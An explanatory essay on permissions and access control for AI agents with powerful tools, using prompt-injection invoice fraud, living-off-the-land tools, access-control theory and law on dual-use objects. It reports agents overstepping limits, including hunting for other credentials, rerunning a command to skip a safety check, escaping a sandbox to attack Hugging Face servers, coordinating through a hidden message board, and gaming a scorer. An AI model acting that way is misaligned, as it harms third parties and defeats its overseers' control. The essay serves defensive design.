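# Permissions and access control for AI agents whose tools can do harm beyond their designed function

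## How an AI agent gets access to tools

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing an action and receiving the result until the task is done. It acts through tools, which are ordinary software that the people setting up the agent have connected to the model so that it can do more than write text. Examples include a web browser, an email account, a program that runs code and an interface to a company's database.

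Each tool can do much more than its designed function, meaning the use for which someone made or provided it. A mail tool that a company connects so that an agent can send a weekly report can send any text to any address. A code tool meant for adding up columns of figures can also delete the files that contain them. Access control is the branch of computer security that deals with this problem, through rules on what a program may do and mechanisms that enforce them. Much of its vocabulary dates from the 1960s and 1970s, when many people began to share one computer and most had no good reason to read everyone else's files. The problem is harder with agents because an agent decides what to do while it is running, partly from text that strangers wrote.

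### One tool call, step by step

A language model produces text and cannot open a file or send a message itself. The ordinary software around it, called the harness, can carry out or refuse the requests in that text. Documentation from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes the coding product Claude Code as the harness and Claude as the model inside it.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, gets access to tools. The harness first assembles a prompt, the full text that the model will receive. The prompt includes a list of tools, with each tool's name, a description in plain English and the arguments it takes. One tool, `shell`, runs commands on the user's machine and requires a single argument, the command. The prompt also includes the current rules on which folders the agent may write to, whether it can reach the network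 and when to ask the user first. The user's request comes at the end.

The model's reply is either an answer to the user, which ends the loop, or a tool call, a structured request to run a named tool with given arguments. For example, if the user has asked for a diagram in a project's README file, the model might call `shell` with the command `cat README.md`, which prints that file. The harness checks the call against its rules and then runs it or rejects it. By default, Claude Code asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. If the call runs, the harness appends the output, here the text of the README, to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model, which again either answers or calls a tool. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

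A rule therefore restricts an agent only if software enforces it after the model makes a request. The note about folders and network access describes the limits to the model but does not enforce them. If the model misreads the note and tries to write to a forbidden folder, only the harness or a sandbox (a boundary that the operating system enforces around a program) can stop it. Microsoft's security advice on agents lists relying on prompts instead of hard limits as a common mistake.

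The loop also puts whatever a tool returns into the same prompt as the user's instructions. Labels in the prompt mark some text as having more weight, but they work only if the model follows them, and a sentence on a web page can read exactly like one from the user.

Many tools come from outside the company that built the harness. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting to tools that Anthropic introduced in 2024 (Granados, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, 2026). A program called a server lists the tools it offers and a harness calls them, so nobody has to write a separate connection for every tool. Developers were downloading MCP's main software kits close to half a billion times a month when the project released the current version in July (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

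### Whose access the agent uses

When the harness runs a command, the operating system has to determine who is making the request and whether they may access what the command needs. It usually checks permission against an access-control list. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 survey whose terms are still widely used in the field, defines this as a list of the principals who may access an object. A principal is any entity to which the system grants access, usually a person's account.

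*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) presents permissions as a table with a row for each user and a column for each file. In its example, Alice and Carol may write to a file named `foo`, and Bob has no access to it. The column for `foo` is that file's access-control list.

Saltzer and Schroeder also set out eight principles for designing such systems, two of which apply directly to agents. Least privilege means that every program and every user should work with only the access the job needs. This limits the damage from an accident or error, and it shortens the investigation afterwards because fewer programs could have misused any given privilege. The military's "need-to-know" rule is the same idea. Complete mediation means that the system must check every access to every object and reliably identify the source of each request. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of systems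 that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the user's rights may have changed since. They offered the principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, so a design that breaks one should be reviewed carefully.

Complete mediation is difficult to achieve in a harness alone. The harness handles `python report.py` as one tool call, but the script may open a thousand files and a dozen network connections that don't pass through the harness. Tools from other sources add to the difficulty. Bolin notes that Codex's sandbox covers only its own `shell` tool, and that tools from Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers have to supply their own guardrails. *Tools* (2026), the part of the MCP standard that governs tools, requires servers to validate inputs and control access, but only recommends that the program on the agent's side ask a person to confirm sensitive operations.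 Microsoft wants every downstream service to check the agent's rights again on each call rather than assume that an earlier program has done so.

Least privilege is also hard to apply because access-control lists name people's accounts and seldom name single programs. Keeping a list current is manageable for a company's staff but nearly impossible for running programs, which start and stop all day. Miller and colleagues say this is why list-based systems treat everything a person runs as that person. They call the result ambient authority, which is access that a program uses without selecting it, because of the account it runs under. They compare it to a world of doors without keys, where each door opens for anyone entitled to pass.

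*Paradigm Regained*, by Miller and Shapiro, uses the card game Solitaire as an example of a program that gets far more access than it needs. The game has to draw in its window, receive mouse clicks and perhaps save a score to one file. On the common operating systems of the time, it ran with all of its user's access, so it could have searched the user's mail and sold the interesting parts without breaking any of the system's rules. The command `cp`, which copies a file, shows why it is hard to stop giving programs all of their user's access. The user types two file names, which `cp` receives only as text. It then has to open the files itself, so it needs access to every file the user might name.

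An agent started from a person's account runs with that person's permissions, as other programs do. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* says that the product can help with anything users can do from the command line. If the person can read the payroll folder, so can the commands that the agent runs. If a settings file contains the password to the company's live database, the agent can use that password too. Solitaire never used the access it didn't need, because its programmers had decided in advance what the game would do. An agent chooses its commands as it runs, so it may use access that older programs left idle.

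The obvious fix is to give the agent its own account, which Microsoft recommends along with a named owner and a written purpose for each agent. Without these, investigators may be able to tell from the logs which tool ran but not who authorised the action. However, a separate account's permissions can still grow too broad. Microsoft describes a team that gives an agent broad read access, later wants it to fix the problems it finds, and adds broader write access than anyone had planned. Few teams go back to revise such permissions.

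Even an accurate list of permissions can understate what an agent can do. Miller and Shapiro distinguish permission, which is what the rules let a program do directly, from authority, which covers every effect the program can cause, including through other programs. In their example, Alice may read a password file and Bob may not. If Alice sends Bob copies, Bob has the authority to read the file although no rule gives him permission. Bob's permissions are visible in the access lists, but his authority depends on how Alice behaves. Someone who doesn't know how she behaves can only work out an outer limit on his authority, by following every permitted connection and assuming the worst of everyone along the way. This method can establish that Bob cannot read the file, or that he might be able to, but not that he can.

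Miller and Shapiro thought it unclear whether the 1975 principle of least privilege means limiting a program's permissions, which cover what it can do directly, or its authority, which also covers what it can cause through other programs. They considered the difference enormous. For agents, the second reading is safer, because an outsider who loses money is harmed just as much when the agent acts through other programs as when it acts directly.

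### Why an agent takes a dangerous action

Excess access can do harm only if an agent uses it. Anthropic's account of Claude Code's auto mode, in which a second model approves or blocks actions in the user's place, gives four reasons an agent might do so: overeagerness, honest mistakes, prompt injection and a misaligned model.

An overeager agent understands what the user wants but goes further than the user would allow. In one of Anthropic's examples, an agent ran into a login error and, instead of asking for help, searched settings files for other access tokens, which programs use as passwords. Any token it found might have belonged to a different job. Anthropic also attributes two other incidents to overeagerness: one agent copied an engineer's token to an internal computing cluster, and another tried to restructure a live database.

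An agent makes an honest mistake when it misjudges what its action will affect. In one case, a user typed "cancel my job", and the agent searched the jobs on a shared cluster, picked the one with the closest name and tried to delete it, though it could have been a colleague's.

Prompt injection is text in a page, file or message that an agent reads and wrongly treats as instructions. It works because the agent's loop mixes text from different sources. In Anthropic's example, a file contains a request to post the project's private settings, which often include passwords, to a web address "for validation". An agent that complies becomes what security researchers call a confused deputy, a program that has legitimate access and is led to use it by someone who doesn't, in this case whoever wrote the request.

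A misaligned model pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic gives no real example, but a simple hypothetical would be a coding agent that turns off its activity log because its user would stop it after reading the log. Anthropic did not see such behavior in practice in the first half of 2026, though it tested each model for it before release. This observation does not cover later models.

Anthropic selected these incidents from its own log, so they show that agents do such things but not how often. In both cases, the agent had more access than its task required. The agent that went looking for tokens could read the files where tokens might be, and the agent that tried to delete a job could send the cluster a deletion request for a job it had only guessed at.

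Anthropic points out that all four causes also have the same remedy, which is to block the action. Blocking a deletion leaves the files intact whether the agent was careless, deceived or hostile, and nobody has to work out which beforehand. This is the main argument for permissions over better instructions, but it holds only if the agent can't get around the block. In another of Anthropic's examples, a command to release new software failed a preliminary safety check, and the agent ran it again with an option that skips the check. Because the agent could use that option, the check was only advisory.

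### The invoice agent

For example, a company whose suppliers email their invoices might set up an agent to read each invoice, check it against the ledger, draft the payment, and email a summary to the finance manager, who releases the payments. This invoice agent has five tools, which let it read email, send email, run Python code to compare totals, browse the web to look up suppliers, and use the accounting system. An accounts clerk starts the agent every morning from her own account.

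An attacker who has broken into a supplier's mail adds a sentence in small print under the total on an invoice. Posing as the supplier, the attacker writes that the supplier has changed banks and asks the recipient to update the supplier's record before paying, using the account number below, which is the attacker's.

The harness runs the call to read mail and appends the whole invoice to the prompt. The model treats the sentence in the small print as part of its task and calls the accounting system to change the bank details. The system accepts the change because the clerk's account has the right to edit supplier records, which is part of her job. The agent then drafts a payment of the correct amount to the thief's account. No rule permits the agent to pay anybody, but the manager who releases the drafts compares only the amounts, not the account numbers. In practice, the agent therefore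 has the authority to send the company's money to the thief.

Every program in this chain worked as its makers intended, and every check gave the correct result for the condition it tested. The company also can't tell the agent to ignore every sentence saying that a supplier has changed banks, because suppliers sometimes do.

The company must first list the effects each of the five tools can have, alone or combined with the others, regardless of its intended use. It can then define which effects count as misuse, including some that are ordinary work when the clerk does them herself. Next, it can limit the agent's access to what reading, checking, drafting and summarising invoices require, and enforce those limits in software where the model's output cannot override them. Some legitimate requests will still fall outside the limits, such as a real change of bank, and the company must assign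 someone to approve them. Finally, the company tests the system by mailing itself an invoice with an instruction in small print and checking where the payment would go.

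## Finding out what each tool can do besides its job

The company needs more than the tools' descriptions to list what the invoice agent's five tools can do under the clerk's account, because developers write those descriptions to explain the designed function. People who defend ordinary computers against intruders have studied the same problem for longer.

### Living off the land

Intruders who get into a company's computers often use the programs already there instead of bringing their own, which security specialists call living off the land. *Living off the Land*, a guide from the non-profit Center for Internet Security, lists 13 Windows programs that attackers commonly use to download and run malicious code, including PowerShell, which administrators use to run commands.

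LOLBAS is a public catalogue of such programs. Under the criteria in its *Living Off The Land Binaries and Scripts (and now also Libraries)*, a file must be signed by Microsoft, come with Windows or be available from Microsoft, and have "unexpected" functionality that would help an intruder. The catalogue leaves out intended uses, except for ways to bypass a list of approved programs. For example, it includes AppInstaller, a Windows program for installing apps, because it can download a file from the internet.

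In *Survivalism*, Barr-Smith, Ugarte-Pedrero and colleagues measured how common the practice is in Windows malware. They collected 31.8 million samples and obtained behavior reports for about 16 million. On average, 9.41% of samples used programs in this way, compared with 26.26% of samples linked to advanced attack groups, many of them state-sponsored. These figures count malicious files, so they don't show how often human intruders do the same by typing commands.

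Their experiments also show why it is hard to recognise misuse from the program involved. They used each of six Windows programs to try to open a remote connection for an attacker on machines protected by ten antivirus products. The products blocked four of the 60 attempts. Nine months after the researchers warned the manufacturers, the products blocked 25, but the researchers got past 19 of those blocks by changing the hidden code but not the command. Some manufacturers said that stricter rules would cause false alarms, since administrators run the same programs for legitimate reasons.

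The LOLBAS entry test is too narrow for an agent's tools, because a tool can also do harm through its intended use. Barr-Smith and colleagues found that many attacks use Windows programs as their makers intended. Similarly, an agent's mail tool can do harm just by sending mail, for example if it sends the company's ledger to a thief.

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit known for its lists of common software risks, published its top ten risks for agents in December 2025 (OWASP, 2025). The second entry, "Tool Misuse and Exploitation", covers both kinds of harm. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* summarises it as the misuse of legitimate tools through unsafe chaining, ambiguous instructions or manipulated tool outputs. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) gives Amazon's assistant, Amazon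 Q, as a real case.

Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, gives the example of a tool that accepts plain-English requests, such as a request to clean up old items and provide a summary. An attacker supplies text that leads the agent to treat valid records as old and delete them. The agent then uses its mail tool, also with permission, to send the summary and the affected data outside the company. Every call is within the rules, so checking each call separately would not block any of them.

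### The package cache at OpenAI

Agents can also find harmful uses for a tool without an attacker like the one in Sotiropoulos's example. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. The agents got out of their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, though nobody had asked them to.

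OpenAI's technical report traces the incident to a package cache, a server that keeps copies of software packages. OpenAI ran the tests in sandboxes without direct internet access, but agents often need to install software. The cache, an internal installation of a program called Artifactory, let them install packages without contacting public sites. Many of the sandboxes used the same credentials to access the cache.

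On May 12, an agent in a training run needed a database file that it couldn't reach. It reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have the file, so it left a note on the cache: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents came across such notes the next day and began writing their own, turning the cache into a message board. They didn't need a software flaw to do this, because the shared credentials already let them write files that others could read.

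The agents did need a flaw to reach the internet. By May 26, they had found a way to make the cache fetch outside material for them, partly by using information from the message board. In late June, OpenAI's responders traced unusual network traffic to a test whose agents were using the cache as a message board, and the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop.

The cache broke down under the agents' traffic on July 4. OpenAI rebuilt it, withdrew the shared credentials from new tests, blocked the vulnerable functions and restricted the requests that agents could make. On July 8, agents started a new message board by writing messages in folder names. They also found another flaw that gave them internet access. They then used login credentials exposed online and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run code on 41 of its servers and download four private code repositories.

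OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the week of July 7 to 13. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that they counted about 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages on the board, and that 700 of the agents joined the attack. According to OpenAI, the agents were looking for the test's solutions online, but METR and Redwood found that the agents could already produce answers without solving the tasks as intended, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it.

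OpenAI describes a smaller case from training, in which an agent had to publish a post on a test social media site and make it show a particular update time. The agent had an ordinary browser for operating the site, but the site's interface had no way to set the time. The agent explored its surroundings and found that the browser ran with administrator rights. It used the browser to take full control of the machine and then changed the time. In another task, an agent had to recreate a program it couldn't see, using a tool that compared its results with the original's. It exploited a flaw in that setup to get at the original and copied it.

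Both agents received a reward. OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, which makes behavior more likely when a grader scores it highly. A grader that checks only the time on the post gives the same score however the agent changed it. OpenAI found that this kind of probing increased during one of the training runs behind the research model that drove the attack. This is consistent with reward having taught the behavior, although a model might also probe more as it becomes more skilled. OpenAI adds that the line between acceptable and unacceptable behavior is hard to draw in training, because people often want an agent to find a shortcut.

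Agents probed most often when the tools they expected were missing or broken. Impossible tasks had a similar effect. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Someone who gives an agent a tool should therefore also ask what the agent could use instead if that tool fails.

After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. With ChatGPT's harness and system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a user's request), this tendency could fall more than 100-fold. Elsewhere in its report, OpenAI describes a drop to under 1% of the baseline, but attributes it to Codex's harness and system prompt and calls the experiments preliminary.

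In both comparisons the harness and the prompt changed together, so the results don't separate the effect of software that can refuse a call from that of instructions that a model can ignore. Forlini also notes that OpenAI did not publish the prompt it gave the agents in the incident. Even a 100-fold drop may not be enough when many agents share what they find. On July 10, one agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board for the other agents.

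### An inventory of effects

The message board was possible before any agent thought of it, so a careful look at the cache could have revealed it. An inventory of effects is a way to look. It records what each tool can do under the account it will use, regardless of its purpose. LOLBAS already sorts Windows programs partly by effect, such as running code, downloading or copying files. For an agent's tools, six questions cover most of the ground:

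- Does the tool read private data? The answer should cover everything the account can open, including files the task doesn't need.
- Does it take in text from outside? Such text can carry a prompt injection.
- Does it send data out? A web search does, because the search terms leave the company.
- Does it change state? This means anything that remains after the call ends, such as a file, a database record or a message in someone's inbox.
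- Does it run code? If so, it can often produce the other effects as well.
- Does it alter permissions, for instance by sharing a folder, creating an account or issuing a token?

Finding out what a tool can do besides its job requires reading the documentation for every argument it accepts and checking what the account it uses is allowed to do. Trying the tool on a test copy of the system, with arguments its designer wouldn't have expected, also helps. For OpenAI's package cache, an inventory of these abilities would have recorded that agents could change state, since they could write files. The next question would have been who else could read those files.

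The notes on each effect should also include whether anyone can reverse it, how quickly and at what cost. A deleted file may be recoverable from a backup, but nobody can make a recipient forget a message. The notes should also include who owns what the effect changes. OpenAI could accept a risk to its own cache, but it had no right to accept one on Hugging Face's behalf.

The table gives the invoice agent's inventory, assuming that Python can use the network and the browser is signed in to the clerk's accounts.

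| Tool | Reads private data | Takes in outside text | Sends data out | Changes state | Runs code | Alters permissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read email | Yes | Yes | No | Marks messages as read | No | No |
| Send email | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Run Python | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Browse the web | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only scripts in web pages | Yes, in the clerk's web accounts |
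| Accounting system | Yes | Yes, in invoice details | No | Yes | No | If the clerk may add users |

The company wanted Python for sums, so the tool only needs to run code on figures the agent supplies. Every other "yes" in that row is access the job doesn't need. The accounting system has fewer entries, but a change to a supplier's bank details can be particularly hard to put right. The company can cancel a draft payment until the manager releases it, and it can correct the bank details at any time. But if it pays the supplier while the details are wrong, the money may be gone, and the company still owes the supplier.

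### Checking combinations

An inventory of single tools misses what they can do together. According to OpenAI, agents can combine flaws, credentials and permissions into paths that people may not see when they assess each weakness separately. In one such path, agents used a public web page screenshot service, which was working as designed, to fetch data from Hugging Face's servers and return it to them as an image.

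Five tools form 26 combinations of two or more. A set of *n* tools forms 2ⁿ − *n* − 1, so an agent with 20 tools has more than a million, too many to review by hand. It is easier to trace the effects by asking, for each tool that brings something in, which other tools could pass it on or act on it.

For the invoice agent, 15 of the 26 combinations include Python. Python alone can already do most of what the other tools can, as all-purpose programming languages usually can, so these combinations tell the company little until it confines Python. The other 11 consist of six pairs, four sets of three and one set of four. The pairs show most of the danger:

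| Pair | What the agent could do with both |
|---|---|
| Read email, send email | Forward any message in the clerk's mailbox to anyone |
| Read email, browse the web | Reset the passwords of web accounts that send their reset links by email |
| Read email, accounting system | Change a supplier's bank details because an email asks for it |
| Send email, browse the web | Copy a false notice from a web page and mail it to suppliers in the clerk's name |
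| Send email, accounting system | Mail the ledger to an outsider |
| Browse the web, accounting system | Type supplier records into a form on any website |

The two mail tools also let the agent leave messages for later runs and for other agents. If the agent sends a message to the clerk's own address on Monday, it may read that message in a new run on Tuesday. An instruction that an attacker hid in Monday's invoice could survive this way even after someone deletes the invoice. Other agents with access to the same mailbox could read it too, so the company has to check combinations of tools across all the agents that share a service.

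A precaution that looks sound for a pair of tools can fail in a larger set. Suppose the company tells the agent to look up a supplier on the web before changing any bank details. An attacker's email can include a link to a fake website that confirms the new account number. The agent reads the email, visits the site and updates the record, and the check makes the fraud look more legitimate. Some combinations of tools are so dangerous that the company should rule them out when it chooses which tools to give the agent.

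### Why no list is complete

Even a thorough inventory contains only the effects somebody has thought of. Millions of people have used Windows programs and many hostile experts have studied them, yet people still find new uses for them. In August 2023, the security company Pentera (2023) reported that it had searched for programs missing from LOLBAS and found 12. The same month, NCC-CSIRT (2023), a Nigerian computer security team, relayed news that the catalogue would soon include the mail program Outlook and the database program Access.

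There is also a mathematical limit. In *Protection in Operating Systems*, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) asked whether a general method could determine if a given right might ever spread to someone who shouldn't have it. They described a system by a table *P*, like the one in *Capability Myths Demolished*, in which the entry *P*[*s*, *o*] is the set of rights that subject *s* (a user or running program) has to object *o* (such as a file).

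Commands change the table. Each command first checks whether certain entries contain certain rights. If they do, it performs a fixed list of basic operations, which can add or delete a right and create or destroy a subject or an object. In one example, Sam creates two files, Code and Data, and gives Joe the right to execute Code and read Data. The command that shares a file works only if Sam owns it. The safety question is whether any sequence of commands, starting from a given table, could put a particular right where it doesn't belong.

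Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can answer this question correctly for every system. Their proof makes a table behave like a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to fixed rules. As *Weird Machines in Transport Layer Security* (2026) summarises it, each subject represents a cell of the tape, and rights represent the symbols and the machine's current state. Each of the machine's rules becomes a command. If the entry for a cell contains a certain state and symbol, the command replaces the symbol and moves the state to a neighbouring cell.

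The last step is to arrange the commands so that a particular right appears only if the machine stops. A method that could always predict whether the right will appear could then also predict whether any Turing machine will stop, which Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do.

Harrison and colleagues pointed out that, despite this result, someone may still be able to prove a particular system safe. They also gave an algorithm for systems in which each command performs only one basic operation, though they thought such systems unrealistic. Tripunitara and Li's *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited* later corrected an error in a proof about these systems. The general result still holds for some fairly simple systems. Bishop's *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model* reports that the question stays undecidable even if commands can never delete anything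 and test for no more than two rights, but that an algorithm exists if they test for only one.

*Weird Machines in Transport Layer Security* argues that useful software can acquire powers similar to a Turing machine's by accident, though it accepts that the 1976 construction, an access system that imitates a Turing machine, was artificial. Its example is TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. TLS implementations provide memory, arithmetic, conditions and repetition because secure communication needs them. This makes it risky to assume that a system is simple because its designers meant it to be, though it doesn't show that a company's permissions have the same property.

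Also in 1976, Jones, Lipton and Snyder (1976), in *A Linear time algorithm for deciding security*, showed that a more restricted system avoids the problem. In their take-grant model, a diagram of arrows shows who holds which rights over what, and only four rules can change it:

- Take: if Alice has the "take" right over Bob, she can acquire any right that Bob has.
- Grant: if Alice has the "grant" right over Bob, she can give him any right that she has.
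- Create: Alice can create something new and hold rights over it.
- Remove: Alice can give up a right.

An algorithm can determine whether a given person could obtain a right by looking for suitable chains of take and grant arrows. The work grows only in proportion to the size of the diagram, even though any number of new objects can be created. The algorithm can give a clear answer because designers can't invent their own commands, as they can in the general case. This restriction rules out policies that the four rules can't express.

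Tracing rights is still not enough, because information can move without any transfer of rights. Under "post", one of Bishop's four rules for this, information can pass between two people as through a mailbox if one can write to an object and the other can read it. OpenAI's message board fits this rule. No agent gained a new right by reading another's note, so an analysis that traced only rights would have missed the board. Tracing information as well would have found it.

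Neither analysis would have found the route to the internet. Bishop calls a system safe if its rules never let a right or information reach the wrong place, and secure if its software also implements those rules correctly. The cache's software did not implement its rules correctly, so an inventory has to treat a service that can reach the internet as a possible route there, even if its settings forbid that use.

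A company can make the question answerable by limiting how access may change while the agent works. If the agent can't create accounts, issue tokens or share files, the connections between its tools stay fixed and the company can trace them. The company should also allow only the uses it has examined, since a list of forbidden uses covers only those already discovered. OpenAI's July repairs blocked the routes that responders had found, but agents had new ones within days.

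The inventory also goes out of date. OpenAI warns that several seemingly unrelated changes, made over days or weeks, can together open a gap. The finance company should therefore redo its table whenever it adds or updates a tool or changes what the clerk's account may do. As long as Python can use the network and everything in that account, the table is unreliable even when it is up to date, because the agent can write a program that connects the other tools in ways nobody listed.

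## How the law judges ordinary objects used for harm

The inventory lists the effects the invoice agent's tools can have, but not which of them the company should treat as misuse. A Python script that adds up invoices and one that sends the ledger to a thief both use ordinary features of Python. Courts and legislators have faced the same problem with hammers, kitchen knives and cricket bats, and more recently with software. Their tests depend partly on the object and partly on the people who made it, carried it or handed it over.

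### Made, adapted or intended to injure

In England and Wales, section 1 of the Prevention of Crime Act 1953 makes it an offence to have an offensive weapon in a public place without lawful authority or a reasonable excuse. The Act defines an offensive weapon as "any article made or adapted for use for causing injury to the person", or anything else that its carrier intends for that use.

*Offensive weapons*, a chapter of Ormerod and Laird's criminal law textbook (2021), gives examples of objects that the law treats as weapons. Daggers and knuckle-dusters are made to injure people, and a chair leg studded with nails has been adapted for that purpose. Courts have also treated a pick-axe handle and a drum of pepper as weapons because of what their carriers meant to do with them. A weapon that also has a harmless function is still a weapon, as the Court of Appeal held in the case of a flick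 knife that was also a cigarette lighter.

These distinctions determine what each side must prove. If the object is a dagger, the prosecution need only show that the defendant had it in public, and the defendant must then prove an excuse. If it is a cricket bat, the prosecution must prove that the defendant intended to injure someone, not merely that they were reckless about what might happen.

Courts accept few excuses for carrying a potential weapon. In the case of a plumber who said he used a butterfly knife to cut aluminium, the court held that an innocent purpose is not automatically a reasonable excuse. The court could also consider whether he needed the knife and how close in time his carrying it was to the work. An Edinburgh taxi driver had no excuse for keeping a weighted rubber hose in case a passenger turned violent, because he faced no particular threat at the time.

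The Act punishes carrying a weapon, not using it. Hickinbottom (2026) explains the difference in *R v Kalinga*, a Court of Appeal judgment about a street fight in Bournemouth. A passer-by handed Anthony Kalinga one of his opponent's crutches, and Kalinga hit the opponent with it within a second or two. A jury convicted him of both assault and having an offensive weapon. The court quashed the weapon conviction because Kalinga had taken the crutch and decided to use it as part of the assault.

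That rule dates from 1975, when judges considered a carpenter who had taken a hammer from his case during an argument at a London Underground station and struck a man on the head. They held that the prosecution must show that the person had formed the intention to use the object as a weapon before any occasion for violence arose. The carpenter had no such intention when he set out with his tools. In another case, the conviction stood because the man already intended to use a cricket bat as a weapon when he left a house to join a fight 30 metres away. The judges in the carpenter's case described the Act's purpose as "preventive justice". Other laws already punished assault, and Parliament wanted the police to be able to act earlier.

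Laws on burglars' tools give less weight to an object's design. Section 25 of the Theft Act 1968 (*Going equipped for stealing, etc*) applies to anyone who has any article with them away from home for use in a burglary or theft. If someone made or adapted the article for such a crime, that is evidence of the carrier's purpose. An ordinary screwdriver is enough if the prosecution can prove the purpose another way.

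The American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code* (1985), which the institute adopted in 1962 as a model for state legislatures, takes into account an object's design, the person's purpose and the circumstances. Under section 5.06, a person commits an offence by possessing an "instrument of crime" with the purpose of using it criminally. The term covers anything specially made or adapted for crime, as well as anything commonly used for crime that the person possesses in circumstances that don't rule out an unlawful purpose. Section 210.0(4) defines a deadly weapon by how someone uses it or intends to use it, so a car qualifies when its driver aims it at a crowd.

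American states disagree about how far to extend laws against burglars' tools. New Jersey Courts' *Manufacturing of Burglar's Tools*, a set of model jury instructions, requires a tool that people design, adapt or commonly use for the crime, not just one that someone could use that way. Massachusetts judges, following *Instruction 8.180* (2009), can tell juries that screwdrivers, chisels and kitchen knives may count as burglars' tools, but the defendant must have intended to break in with them, which protects people who own them for ordinary purposes.

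### Hacking tools

Software raises the problem more sharply, because the programs that criminals use to find weak computers are often the ones that defenders use to protect them. The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 forbids unauthorised access to computers, and Parliament later extended it to tools. Section 3A, which appears in the Act under the heading *Computer misuse offences*, creates three offences:

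- making, adapting or supplying an article with the intention that someone will use it for computer crime
- supplying an article in the belief that it is likely to help someone commit such a crime
- obtaining an article to use for such a crime, or to supply to someone who will.

An article can be any program or data. Possession alone is not an offence.

The second offence worried security researchers most because it requires no criminal intention. *Hacking tools are legal for a little longer* (2007), a post on the University of Cambridge security researchers' blog Light Blue Touchpaper, uses nmap as an example. Administrators and intruders both use it to find the machines and services on a network. Someone could offer nmap for download for years, then check the website's logs and find that most downloads come from a country known for computer crime. Continuing to offer it after that might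 be an offence, though a supplier who never checked the logs might be safe.

In *Business as usual*, Stuttard (2008) reported that people had downloaded his security-testing program Burp 10,483 times in the previous month. He was certain that some of them used it unlawfully, and thought the same was true of every popular security tool.

The answer depends partly on what "likely" means. The Home Office, the ministry responsible for the law, said it meant a chance of more than 50%. That reading makes sense if the test applies to each copy of a program. A supplier of 10,000 copies can be sure that criminals have some of them and still believe that any particular copy probably belongs to an honest user. If the test applied to the program as a whole, almost every popular tool would fail it.

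The Crown Prosecution Service's *Computer Misuse Act*, its guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales, requires the supplier to have believed that criminal use of the article was likely. Mere suspicion isn't enough, and the guidance gives no percentage threshold. Prosecutors should look at what the article does and how much thought the supplier gave to its users, for example whether the supplier sent it to a vetted list of security professionals or posted it openly. They should also ask whether it was developed solely for computer crime, whether it is widely available through legitimate commercial channels, whether many people use it lawfully, how many have installed it, and how the criminal use compares with its original purpose.

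Light Blue Touchpaper's *Hacking tool guidance finally appears* accepts that the test of how widely a program is installed should protect Perl, a programming language with millions of users. But it notes that the guidance affects only the decision to prosecute, and a court would apply the Act itself. One reader added that a new program has no users yet, so it fails several of the tests even if its author is honest.

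The Budapest Convention, a 2001 international treaty on cybercrime, has a narrower rule. Article 6 covers devices and programs "designed or adapted primarily" to commit computer crimes. According to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report*, the drafters considered limiting it to tools designed exclusively for crime, but feared that prosecutors could almost never prove this. They also rejected a rule that covered every tool and relied on intent alone. They chose "primarily" as a compromise and expected it to exclude most dual-use tools. The Convention also requires direct intent that the tool be used for a crime, and it exempts tools created for authorised testing or for protecting a computer system.

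Section 3A applies to "any article" and has no explicit exemption for testing. However, the offences it refers to involve unauthorised acts, so they don't include a test that the computer's owner has agreed to. The researchers' objection is therefore strongest when a supplier can't control who downloads a tool, and weaker when a consultant obtains one for a client's test.

The Act's ban on unauthorised access is also still disputed. The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* reported in May 2026 that the government planned to protect researchers who scan systems connected to the internet, but only if they held an accreditation that about 300 people had. They would have to carry out the tests personally, and the plans didn't address tests run by AI agents. Computer Weekly's *CYBERUK '26* (2026) describes a Portuguese law that bases protection on researchers'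 conduct instead. They must act only to find flaws, report them immediately and avoid causing harm.

Judges have also had to decide when employees misuse access their employer gave them, under the Computer Misuse Act. The Crown Prosecution Service describes a case in which an employee with access to certain client accounts obtained data she knew she wasn't authorised to see and passed it to people who forged credit cards. The House of Lords held that this could be unauthorised access, but that an employee is guilty only if the employer has clearly defined the limits of her authority.

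In one case, two police officers asked a computer operator to look up information in a police database, without saying that they wanted it for private reasons. The House of Lords later said that the operator had arguably done nothing unauthorised, because his job was to answer officers' requests made in the proper form. The operator resembles the confused deputy of computer security, as does an invoice agent that follows an instruction found in an invoice. In both cases the request looks proper, so the misuse can't be detected from the request itself.

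### People who supply or lend

The people who make or supply a tool usually don't take part in the harm others do with it. The US Supreme Court has considered their responsibility in copyright cases. In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), film studios sued Sony because people used its video recorders to copy television programmes. The court found Sony not liable because the recorder was capable of substantial lawful uses, such as recording a programme to watch later. In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), it held that companies distributing file-sharing software could be liable if they actively encouraged copyright infringement, even though the software also had lawful uses.

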